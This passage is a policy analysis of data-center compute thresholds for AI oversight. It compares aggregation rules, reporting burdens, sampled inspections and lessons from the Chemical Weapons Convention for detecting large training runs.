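Even in the United States, federal electricity sales statistics don't identify data centers. Aldern explains in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that utilities' reports tend to divide customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport. A Harvard-led study therefore had to estimate electricity use from the locations and sizes of 403 very large data centers. The 142 sites it included in Virginia accounted for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages are shares of different totals, and the study left out smaller sites, but the gap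 suggests that outsiders can miss a lot without a utility's help.

Some American utilities will soon have to name their largest customers to grid authorities. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have approved a register of loads of 50 MW or more in PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. A register like this identifies individual sites without relying on their operators to report them.

### Sites that generate their own power

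A utility's records can understate a site's size if the site generates some of its own electricity. A data center that uses 60 MW but generates 45 MW on site would look like a 15 MW customer, below the 20 MW threshold in the grid-cost law. A site with no grid connection wouldn't appear at all. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively easy way to hide from power monitoring at any scale.

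Some cryptocurrency miners have bypassed the grid for years, though not necessarily to hide. EIA describes a mine in Pennsylvania that gets its power directly from the nuclear plant next door, and others that burn waste gas from wells. The Harvard study left out data centers with their own off-grid gas power, according to TechRadar's *So much for green AI*.

Senator Tom Cotton's Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act of 2026, or DATA Act, would encourage more such sites by creating a new kind of electricity supplier, the "consumer-regulated electric utility". It could serve only new loads and would have to be physically separate from the grid. In return, as Mondaq explains, it would be exempt from federal rules on rates, corporate oversight, reliability and grid connections. A supplier that connected to the grid even for backup would lose the exemption. The bill was still a proposal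 in March 2026, when Representative Nick Begich planned to introduce a companion bill in the House.

Companies may build their own power plants whether or not the bill passes. Mondaq notes that a new grid connection can take five to ten years and that seven technology companies have pledged to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need.

Outsiders could still find an off-grid site through its permits and generators, since the DATA Act would not change state and local permitting. EIA's power plant reports cover nearly every plant in the country and could reveal some of these sites, although a plant with no grid connection might not have to file them. The proposed data center survey avoids part of this problem because its threshold is the site's IT capacity, regardless of where the power comes from. But EIA would have to know that the site existed before it could send the form.

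## What counts as one data center when sites are linked

EIA's proposed survey would cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Two campuses 50 km apart would share neither, but their chips could still train one model together over a fiber link. A capacity threshold therefore needs an aggregation rule specifying which buildings, sites or owners to count together toward the limit. Without one, a developer could stay under a 20 MW threshold indefinitely by building 19 MW at a time.

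### What existing rules add together

The simplest rules count only what is at a single site. Executive Order 14110 counted a cluster only if all its machines were in a single data center. The Ratepayer Protection Act would add up peak demand at a single site or campus, according to BTW Media. Someone still has to decide where a site ends, and a May 2026 bill from Senator Adam Schiff leaves this to FERC (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill covers groups of facilities with a combined peak demand above 50 MW at a single site, and FERC would have to consider who owns them. FERC could presumably treat a campus as one site even if a public road ran through it.

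Pennsylvania's model tariff for connecting large customers to the grid combines the loads of neighboring customers, even if they have different owners. According to National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers*, it applies to single customers above 50 MW and to several "closely located" customers that reach 100 MW together. This makes sense for a utility, because neighbors may strain the same power lines, but an AI regulator has little reason to combine two unrelated firms whose chips never exchange data. The tariff's use of gross load is more useful for AI oversight, because it prevents a site from staying under the threshold by generating some of its own power.

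Other rules group sites by who owns or controls them. According to Legal 500, under the September 30 draft of BAAJA, several sites under common ownership or control could together reach the 20 MW threshold. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (2026), a bill about connecting large loads, would add up loads under common "affiliation", which might include joint ventures.

An owner-based rule is hard to escape by splitting a project, but it can cover companies that have no large data center. A phone company with forty half-megawatt sites would reach 20 MW. Covering that company may do little harm under a law about grid costs, such as BAAJA, because a small site needs little new equipment. An oversight law, however, might require the company to fill in a form for each site.

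BIS's 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition and counted machines as one cluster if links of over 300 Gbit/s joined them. However, the operative text in the Federal Register refers to "data center networking", while the introduction refers only to "networking". An operator could argue that a cable between two cities is not data center networking. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves less room for this argument, since it also counts chips that work together over a network of any speed.

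The proposed AI Environmental Impacts Act covers a "connected group" of facilities above 50 MW. On its own, "connected" could mean that the facilities share a power supply, are linked by fiber or sit on adjoining land, and these meanings would produce very different groups.

Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, to decide what to list as one data center. It groups buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not they are networked. This suits outside researchers, who can measure the distance between two buildings but can't see how much data passes between them.

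The rules also differ on timing. The BAAJA draft counted phased projects at their expected full size, so it would have treated the first of four planned 6 MW buildings as part of a 24 MW load. BIS would have required companies to report only what they planned to do within six months.

### How the rules would count Microsoft's Fairwater sites

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, about 1,000 km away in Wisconsin. It said a dedicated fiber network would let the sites work together on training jobs too large for a single facility, but it didn't report a completed training run. The Wisconsin site is unfinished, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to be fully operational until 2028.

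| Rule | How it would count the two sites |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Two clusters |
| BIS proposal | One cluster, if the long-distance link qualifies |
| BAAJA draft, 20 MW protections | One load, because Microsoft owns both |
| BAAJA draft, transmission pricing | Two sites, because they are in different locations |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | One or two, depending on what "connected" means |
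| Ratepayer Protection Act | Two sites |
| Epoch AI's database | Two sites |

The link is almost certainly fast enough for the BIS proposal, because a single modern optical channel can carry 400 Gbit/s or more. The BAAJA entry does not account for the draft's exemption for loads that connected before enactment, which would probably exclude much of the existing capacity.

For sites this large, aggregation doesn't affect whether a rule covers them, but it does change the regulator's estimate of the largest possible training run. Epoch AI puts Atlanta at 636 MW of IT power and 769,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 times the executive order's cluster threshold. Wisconsin isn't among Epoch AI's five largest sites by power, so it has at most 473 MW. Together, the two could have up to 1.7 times as much power as Atlanta alone. Under the executive order, Microsoft could have described both clusters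 accurately without reporting that they could work as one.

### How much data the sites have to exchange

Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest version on chips in multiple data centers. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, again in multiple data centers. Google did not give the distances between them. If the buildings were a few kilometers apart, Epoch AI would count them as one site, but they might have counted as separate under the executive order's definition.

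One common way to train a model across sites is to give each site a full copy of the model and different data, then regularly combine the sites' changes. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each site sends two bytes per parameter at every update. Sending those 16 trillion bits takes 53 seconds at 300 Gbit/s and 53 minutes at 5 Gbit/s. Over 50,000 updates, the transfers alone would take a month on the faster link and five years on the slower one. Distance matters much less, since light travels 1,000 km through fiber in about five milliseconds.

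Researchers have found ways to exchange far less data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training models with billions of parameters to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If that held for the trillion-parameter model, the five years of transfers would take less than three weeks, and the chips could keep computing during much of that time.

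Chips joined by slow links can still spend most of their time computing. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents in late 2024. It reported that the machines spent 83 percent of their time computing, or 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. BIS would not have counted those regions as one cluster, because the links were at least 60 times too slow.

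The largest of these experiments are still well below the frontier. Covenant-72B, which contributors trained over the internet and released in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. This is about a seventh of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 1/200 of the executive order's threshold for models. It is also 48 times the level at which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would require approval, so training over slow links can already fall under the strictest proposals.

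Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks, may suit separate sites even better. Many of the machines only generate attempts and send back the results, so they don't need to exchange updates at every step. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers in many places.

### Five sites under a 20 MW rule

Suppose the threshold is 20 MW and a company owns five data centers, each with 15 MW of facility power. The sites are 100 km apart, connected by 5 Gbit/s links, and full of H100s. At a peak PUE of 1.2, each site holds about 8,600 chips, for a total of about 43,000.

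| What the rule adds up | Largest total | Sites covered | H100s covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each site | 15 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Buildings less than 10 km apart | 15 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Machines with links over 300 Gbit/s | 15 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Sites with the same owner | 75 MW | 5 | 43,000 |

At 40 percent of peak speed, one site would need 170 days to reach 10^26 operations. All five together would need 34 days if the links didn't slow them down, and 43 days if communication slowed them by a fifth. A rule that counts each site separately would therefore miss a group of sites that could produce a model above the executive order's threshold in about six weeks.

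Splitting becomes less practical as the training run grows. A developer would need 89 H100 sites of just under 20 MW each to match the computing capacity of Stargate Abilene, or 27 if the sites were as efficient as Epoch AI projects Google's Omaha site will be in 2028. Each site requires land, cooling, a power supply and staff, and a fault at one can delay the others. More sites also mean more officials and suppliers who know about the project. Even companies that link their sites build very large ones, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, which is the fourth-largest in Epoch AI's database by both power and computing capacity.

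This protection is weaker when the threshold is higher. Under a 100 MW rule, 18 H100 sites could match Abilene, or six at the 2028 efficiency. Six sites of nearly 100 MW each would be a normal portfolio for a large cloud company. A drafter who sets a high threshold to spare small operators therefore has a greater need for an aggregation rule.

Ownership is the only test in the table that covers the five sites, but it would also cover five ordinary 15 MW data centers with one owner. The regulator could limit this extra burden by asking owners above the combined threshold whether AI chips at different sites ever work on the same job.

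### Owner, operator and tenant

An owner-based rule fails if the developer rents its sites. If it rents one 15 MW site from each of five companies, it has the same 43,000 H100s as before, but no owner has more than 15 MW. Several companies may also share responsibility for a single site. One may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may run the facility, and a fourth may rent the computing power.

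The American texts don't fully settle who has to report. The executive order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster. The owner of the chips clearly qualifies, but a developer that has reserved the whole cluster for several years might also count as possessing it. In BAAJA's draft reporting section, the main purpose of a "data center entity" had to be housing computing equipment. That fits a data center operator better than an AI developer that uses the machines remotely.

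BIS defined a company to include any "organized group of persons". This might have covered volunteers who pool their computers for one training run, even though no single owner controls the machines. But their internet connections would have been too slow for the machines to count as a reportable cluster, so BIS would have learned of the project only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations.

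Heim and colleagues want cloud companies and other compute providers to keep records and check on their customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Their proposal covers companies that supply computing to their own AI teams, so a developer couldn't avoid the checks by calling its work internal. It doesn't cover services that only offer access to finished models.

Each party has different information:

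| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Power supply, cooling, lease | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
| Compute provider | Chips, network, customer's billing details, computing used | Training data, safety tests, work at other providers |
| AI developer | The whole training run, at every site | The site's power supply and cooling |

Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and measure how much computing it uses, without reading its code or data. But customers might disguise their work, and the paper lists how to guard against this as an unsolved problem. Without access to a customer's code and data, providers currently can't confirm which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

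When a developer divides a training run among several providers, none of them can see the whole run. If five providers each supplied a fifth of a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, each would record 3 × 10^25, well below the executive order's threshold for models. A regulator could find the total by requiring providers to report smaller jobs and adding them up by customer. To recognize that all five jobs belonged to the same company, the regulator would need providers to verify who their customers are and who controls them. The executive order's identification rules for cloud companies applied only to foreign customers, but Heim and colleagues recommend extending them to domestic customers who use computing on the scale of the most advanced models.

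## How coverage and burden change with the threshold

The burden of a threshold depends on how many data centers are above it, and the best public count dates from 2023. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) uses public data, mostly about American and European companies, and gives ranges with 70 percent confidence. The table multiplies its counts by two official estimates of paperwork time. EIA expects its proposed data center survey to take about nine hours a year per respondent, while BIS expected its reports on models and clusters to take 333 hours per company.

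| Facility power | Data centers worldwide (2023) | Hours a year at 9 each | Hours a year at 333 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 | 1,000–2,000 | 37,000–75,000 |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 3,000–12,000 | 112,000–441,000 |
| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 90,000–270,000 | 3.3–10 million |

Lowering a threshold from 100 MW to 10 MW multiplies the number of sites by three to six. Lowering it again to 0.1 MW multiplies the number by another 23 to 30. If each site required 333 hours of work, 30,000 sites would need the equivalent of about 5,000 full-time workers. Pilz and Heim estimate that about 60 percent of data centers belong to the company whose computers they house, and that only a small fraction of even the large ones hold a major AI cluster, so most of these workers would be at organizations with no connection to advanced AI.

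The 2023 counts are now too low. Pilz and Heim thought that global capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even with explosive demand for AI. At that rate, capacity would have tripled by late 2026, although the number of sites would have grown less because the new ones are much larger. Newer counts are partial. EIA expects 1,400 American respondents with at least 1 MW of IT power, and the industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tracks about 5,000 facilities worldwide. Neither count has a breakdown by size that could replace the 2023 figures.

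### How much computing the largest sites hold

If a few sites held nearly all AI computing, a high threshold would lose little coverage. Epoch AI's list of sites by computing capacity showed 39 in operation on June 11, 2026, with a combined 7.7 million H100-equivalents. The list has too few operating sites to calculate a share for the top 50.

| Largest sites | H100-equivalents | Share of the 39 sites | Share of the world total at the end of 2025 |
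|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 million | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 4.4 million | 58% | 22% |
| 20 | 6.2 million | 81% | 31% |
| All 39 | 7.7 million | 100% | 38% |

The last column compares the sites with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's ownership data for the end of 2025. The world had more than that by June, so the true shares were lower. The two columns differ mostly because of what the database leaves out. Because Epoch AI mostly leaves out smaller American sites, the 20 largest will always seem to hold most of the total.

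The apparent concentration also falls as the researchers add sites. Globaia (2026) republishes a September copy of Epoch AI's data that puts the total for the start of June at about 12 million, up from 7.7 million. Part of that increase is an artifact, because the copy assumes each site grew evenly between dated observations and so counts some chips before their building opened. By November 30, according to Epoch AI, the database had 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest accounted for 28 percent of that power.

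The database mostly omits sites between 20 MW and 50 MW, so this evidence doesn't show how much coverage a regulator would gain by lowering a threshold from 50 MW to 20 MW. Epoch AI warns that these sites could together hold a significant amount of AI computing.

Coverage also depends on which computing the rule is meant to cover. Most AI computing probably doesn't go to the most advanced ("frontier") models, as Epoch AI argues from estimates of how much computing the leading developers use. If those developers did all their largest training runs at 20 sites, a rule covering only those sites would reach all of those runs but less than a third of the world's AI chips.

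A 100 MW threshold could have excellent coverage under a reporting rule but poor coverage under a ban on large training runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to take place in a few large data centers if nothing restricts them. If an agreement prohibits such runs, Scher and Thiergart expect violators to work covertly, for instance by spreading a run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

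### Five facilities under five thresholds

A drafter has to define which facilities matter before saying which results are errors. Suppose a rule aims at frontier AI, and a facility matters if it could perform 10^26 operations within a year at 40 percent of its peak speed. That takes about 4,000 H100-equivalents.

The next table applies five thresholds to five facilities, of which the first four are invented and the last is real. It treats the power thresholds as tests of size only, omitting the conditions about purpose that some laws add, and it counts eight-bit operations. The 500 kW threshold refers to IT power, and the 20 and 50 MW thresholds refer to facility power.

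| Facility | Over 16 H100-equivalents | 500 kW | 20 MW | 50 MW | 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster with 512 H100s | Covered (error) | Covered (error) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 12 MW data center without AI chips | Not covered | Covered (error) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 25 MW cryptocurrency mine | Not covered | Covered (error) | Covered (error) | Not covered | Not covered |
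| New AI site with 60 MW of IT power and 100,000 H100-equivalents | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google Omaha | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The university cluster needs about 740 kW of IT power, so it exceeds the European threshold even though it would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. Whether it should be covered depends on the rule's target. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which the cluster's 512 H100s could reach in 23 days at the half speed assumed in the draft. The three high thresholds would therefore be too high for that treaty, because they miss the university cluster.

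The mine falls outside the 10^20 rule only because of how the rule is worded. Mining machines do enormous amounts of integer arithmetic, which the American definition includes. But the definition covers only capacity for training AI, and it requires fast links between machines, which mines don't need.

The new AI site is less certain to be covered than it looks. It has nearly twice the required capacity at eight-bit precision, but if its chips run half as fast at sixteen-bit precision, as H100s do, its capacity is 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, 1 percent below the threshold. The example also assumes rather efficient equipment. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene imply about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, a 60 MW site would have 72,000, fewer than the example assumes.

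Outsiders could find some of these facilities more easily than others:

| Facility | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|
| University cluster | Not from satellite images, though the university may advertise it |
| 12 MW data center | Possibly, but they couldn't tell that it has no AI chips |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Probably, but it could look like an AI site |
| New AI site | Very likely, unless the operator hides it |
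| Google Omaha | Yes, and Epoch AI already tracks it |

A regulator relying on images could therefore find both AI sites that matter, but would also have to investigate the mine and perhaps the ordinary data center.

### Real sites near the thresholds

All five facilities in that comparison are classified correctly at the 50 MW and 10^20 thresholds because none is a medium-sized AI site. Globaia's copy of the database includes several such sites. American rules wouldn't apply to all of them, so the table only compares the numbers.

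| Site | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Over 20 MW | Over 50 MW | Over 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's cluster in Atlanta | 17 MW | 21–24 MW | 11,470 | Yes | No | No |
| CoreWeave in Dalton, Georgia | 28 MW | 34–39 MW | 32,239 | Yes | No | No |
| CoreWeave in Norway | 42 MW | 50–59 MW | 50,773 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft in San Antonio | 47 MW | 56–66 MW | 45,174 | Yes | Yes | No |
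| Alibaba in Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | 203–237 MW | 31,885 | Yes | Yes | No |

All of these sites could perform 10^26 operations within a year. At 40 percent of peak speed, the Atlanta cluster would need about 127 days and the Dalton cluster about 45. The 50 MW threshold excludes both, and the 10^20 threshold excludes four of the five sites. CoreWeave's Norwegian site exceeds 10^20 by only half a percent, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

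Alibaba's Zhangbei site uses four times as much power as CoreWeave's site in Norway, but the researchers estimate that it has less than two-thirds of the computing capacity because they think it contains Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. In June, Epoch AI still listed the site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the 10^20 threshold, but the later estimate put it well below that threshold. The site exceeds both power thresholds several times over, so misidentifying its chips would not change whether it is covered under either.

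The Atlanta cluster is in a building that xAI shares with other tenants, so the whole building's cooling and electricity use would overstate xAI's share. A threshold that applied to each tenant separately could be disputed at 21 to 24 MW. Under a threshold for whole buildings, the landlord would have to report, and the regulator would then have to ask the landlord who the tenants were.

### The gap below what satellites can see

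The 16-chip threshold is about 1/600 of the detection floor of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Someone could break the rule at a site between those sizes, and enforcers would be unlikely to find it from above. This gap is serious for a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 operations, because a cluster just below the detection floor could complete one in little more than a day at half its peak speed.

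The gap is much smaller for a rule aimed at runs of 10^26 operations. Completing one within a year takes 4,000 H100-equivalents, and the floor is 2.5 times that. The American cluster threshold is about five times the floor, so clusters that large should be detectable unless an operator deliberately hides the site.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips out of unmonitored sites, and finding existing hidden sites. They look for the cluster size at which each task stops being feasible. They argue that size matters little for the first two, because inspectors can watch each declared chip and only a few companies make the essential parts of new ones. As the threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes infeasible first. A very low threshold could therefore still constrain the chips governments know about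 but do much less to constrain the rest.

Their conclusion covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. They acknowledge that a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more people could break the agreement.

### More duties for larger sites

A regulator could ask every large data center for a short declaration and ask for a longer report only from those with many AI chips. This would cover more than just the largest sites without requiring an inspection of every one. Suppose 1,325 sites, the top of the 2023 range, exceed 10 MW, and 100 of them have AI clusters that matter for oversight. If all of them filed the longer report, they would spend 441,000 hours a year. If all filed a nine-hour form and only those 100 also filed the longer report, the total would be about 45,000 hours.

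The large AI sites can also easily afford a few weeks of an engineer's work. Under Epoch AI's cost model, an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the 60 MW site in the example would cost around $2.3 billion. The same work could be a real nuisance for a university with one technician looking after its cluster.

Under this arrangement, the operator's own declaration decides which duties apply, so an operator with 30,000 AI chips can get the short form by declaring 3,000. Someone has to check a share of the low declarations, or the second threshold will mostly apply to honest companies.

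The burden also depends on whether companies or individual sites file. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most AI computing, so a regulator could accept a single return from each, with a separate line for every site. The companies would not have to repeat details about their management and procedures, but inspectors would still have to visit each site.

### Inspecting a sample

Random inspections make lying risky without requiring a visit to every site. Suppose 1,000 operators declare that they have no AI chips, and five of them are lying. An agency that visited 50 sites at random each year would have a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 200 visits, the chance would be 67 percent.

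Choosing sites based on evidence works better. If electricity records and images narrowed the list to 100 suspicious sites that included all five liars, the same 50 visits would have a 97 percent chance of reaching at least one. A regulator would still want to choose some sites at random, because operators could otherwise learn which signs lead to an inspection and avoid showing them.

These calculations assume that a visit reveals the lie. That is reasonable for a building full of undeclared AI chips, which are hard to remove at short notice, but less so if the operator declared its chips and lied about how it used them. The 60 MW site could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. With a 5 percent chance of inspection each year, the chance of a visit during those 15 days is about 0.2 percent, so inspectors would need records that let them reconstruct past work.

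In an approach that Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", a site keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A run of 10^26 operations would take only 4 percent of a year's chip-hours at the 60 MW site and about 0.3 percent at Colossus 2, which has almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest sites are the hardest to audit, although they are the easiest to find, because a small error in the accounts could hide a whole training run.

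### Exempting sites without AI chips

Exempting sites with no AI chips would relieve the mine and the 12 MW data center of the burden. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments list certain chips as AI chips, as American export controls do, and exclude data centers that have few or none. Operators would report their chips, and physical inspections would confirm the reports.

The exemption has to expire or require operators to report changes, because an owner could later refill an ordinary data center with AI servers. Requiring an exempt operator to report its first large purchase of AI chips would add almost no burden in most years. A regulator could check these reports against sales records, if it had them.

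Excluding sites with a few thousand AI chips is riskier because the sites might train a model together, so Scher and Thiergart think a treaty may have to cover even relatively small data centers. But they describe a condition that might make some exemptions safer. A site could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a finished model produces, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. A site that only runs finished models for users could accept this limit in return for lighter duties. Inspectors would have to check the cables, and better methods of training over slow links could make the limit less effective.

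### Revising the threshold on a schedule

AI sites have grown so fast that a fixed threshold close to the size of the largest site can fall to a small fraction of it within two years. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power every ten months. In August 2024, the largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the American cluster threshold was 63 percent of that. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,475,000, and the same threshold was about 3 percent of its capacity.

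A regulator could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest site's capacity. At 63 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, the threshold would be about 930,000 H100-equivalents, and among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene would exceed it. The number of covered sites would stay small, but New Carlisle, with 818,000 H100-equivalents, would not be covered despite having ten times the capacity of the largest site two years earlier. A relative threshold suits a rule aimed at whichever sites are largest, but not one aimed at a fixed danger, because a site doesn't become safer when someone else builds a larger one.

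Setting a date for review avoids committing to either approach. If the largest sites keep doubling every seven months, they would grow about 3.3-fold between annual reviews and about 35-fold between reviews held every three years. But frequent changes would make it harder for operators, who plan data centers years ahead, to know which duties will apply when a site opens.

### How chemical inspectors handle thousands of plants

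The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, already combines most of these methods. It bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals needed to make them also have peaceful uses, and thousands of ordinary plants could be misused. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives declarations from governments and sends inspectors to a small share of the plants.

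The treaty puts chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, which face the strictest limits. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that plastics manufacturers use in large quantities. Plants that make other organic chemicals also have to declare themselves if they produce enough. The treaty's Verification Annex sets these thresholds:

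| What the plant makes | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | Notice before a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 chemicals | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

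The thresholds are lower for a few Schedule 2 chemicals that are more dangerous than the rest. The duty to declare applies to plants that process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals as well as those that make them.

Governments have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites, and before the Covid-19 pandemic the OPCW made about 240 industry inspections a year. Its inspectors visit Schedule 2 plants fairly often. About 170 of the 240 inspections were at the more than 4,000 plants in the "other" categories, so those plants could expect an inspection about once every 25 years on average.

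The OPCW selects Schedule 3 and the other organic plants for inspection at random, but it weights the draw by what it knows about each plant and by the need to spread inspections fairly among countries. No plant has to accept more than two inspections a year. No country has to accept more than 20 a year, or three plus 5 percent of the number of its declared sites in these categories, whichever is lower.

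Under that formula, the countries with the most sites get the lightest scrutiny per site. A country with 20 declared sites can receive four visits a year, so each site has up to a 20 percent chance of inspection. The number of visits stops rising at 20, which a country reaches with 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites the chance falls to 2 percent. An AI treaty with the same formula would favor the United States.

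The treaty also exempts plants that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives from the general category, which excludes most oil refineries. Governments later agreed that a mixture containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical doesn't require a declaration. An AI rule could similarly exempt data centers with a few AI chips among many ordinary servers. An amount of computing would be a better cutoff than a percentage, since a small share of a huge site can still be a large cluster.

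### Criticisms of the chemical regime

Tonnage is a crude sign of danger. A refinery-sized plant built around one product may be very hard to convert to weapons production, while a small plant that switches between products could be much more useful to a weapons program and still fall below the 200-tonne threshold. Inspectors have spent many visits on plants that posed little risk. Megawatts are a similarly crude sign of a data center's danger, as the comparison of Alibaba's site with CoreWeave's showed.

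Routine inspections also cover only declared plants. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, declared or not, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A request amounts to an accusation, and the accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. If an AI treaty relies on visits to undeclared data centers, its members could be just as reluctant to request them.

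Syria is the clearest example of a government that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and did not comply. It declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and OPCW staff then spent years trying to resolve gaps in the declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The case involved a military stockpile rather than a sampled factory, but it shows that a declaration proves little when a government is willing to lie and controls access to the evidence.

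Revision has also been slow. Governments first changed the treaty's lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, following the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. The treaty can survive such a delay because the amount of sarin that kills a person is the same as it was in 1997, but any threshold for AI computing would be meaningless after 22 years without revision.

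The chemical regime depends on sampling partly because dangerous capacity is spread over thousands of plants. There are fewer large AI data centers. With 240 inspections a year, an agency could visit each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database more than twice. It could therefore inspect all of the largest sites and save its random visits for the many medium-sized sites and for operators who claim an exemption.

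Evidence of a violation is harder to find in a data center than in a chemical plant. A chemical plant that switches to a banned product may need different equipment and can leave residues that inspectors detect in samples. A data center operator can switch from permitted to prohibited AI work by running different software on the same machines, then copy the model elsewhere. An inspection once every 25 years may somewhat deter violations at a chemical plant, but it would do almost nothing to deter a prohibited training run that lasts two weeks.

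### Objections from industry

CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber of Commerce complained mainly about how much work the BIS proposal would require. That complaint is more persuasive at lower thresholds, where smaller organizations would have to do the same work, and it supports short forms and exemptions rather than having no threshold. It would be hard to call a nine-hour form a serious burden on the owner of a 20 MW data center, which Pilz and Heim estimate costs $100–200 million to build, excluding its computers.

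Supporters of oversight also expect better technology to reduce the burden. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on what chips are doing would let permitted work continue and make monitoring cheaper, which would make governments more willing to adopt it. Most of that technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research, although inspectors with physical access can often do the same job sooner. For now, the alternative is therefore more inspectors on site, which operators are likely to dislike most.

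SIIA's case on the confidentiality of the reports was stronger. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could in future confirm their location remotely, perhaps revealing only the general area. That would protect a site's address better than a visit, but somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location. Remote checks also wouldn't stop an inspector from learning about customers or training methods at sites that require a visit.

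The Center for Data Innovation objected that computing power is a poor measure of risk. Scher and Thiergart partly agree, calling the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk." They use it because a better test, such as requiring a convincing argument that each model is safe, is hard to specify with current knowledge.

The chemical industry accepted a more intrusive system than most of these companies have faced. The main American chemical trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It had helped negotiators design the inspections and protect trade secrets. It also wanted to protect American exports, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. AI companies have no comparable incentive today, since no treaty makes access to customers or chips depend on accepting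 inspectors.
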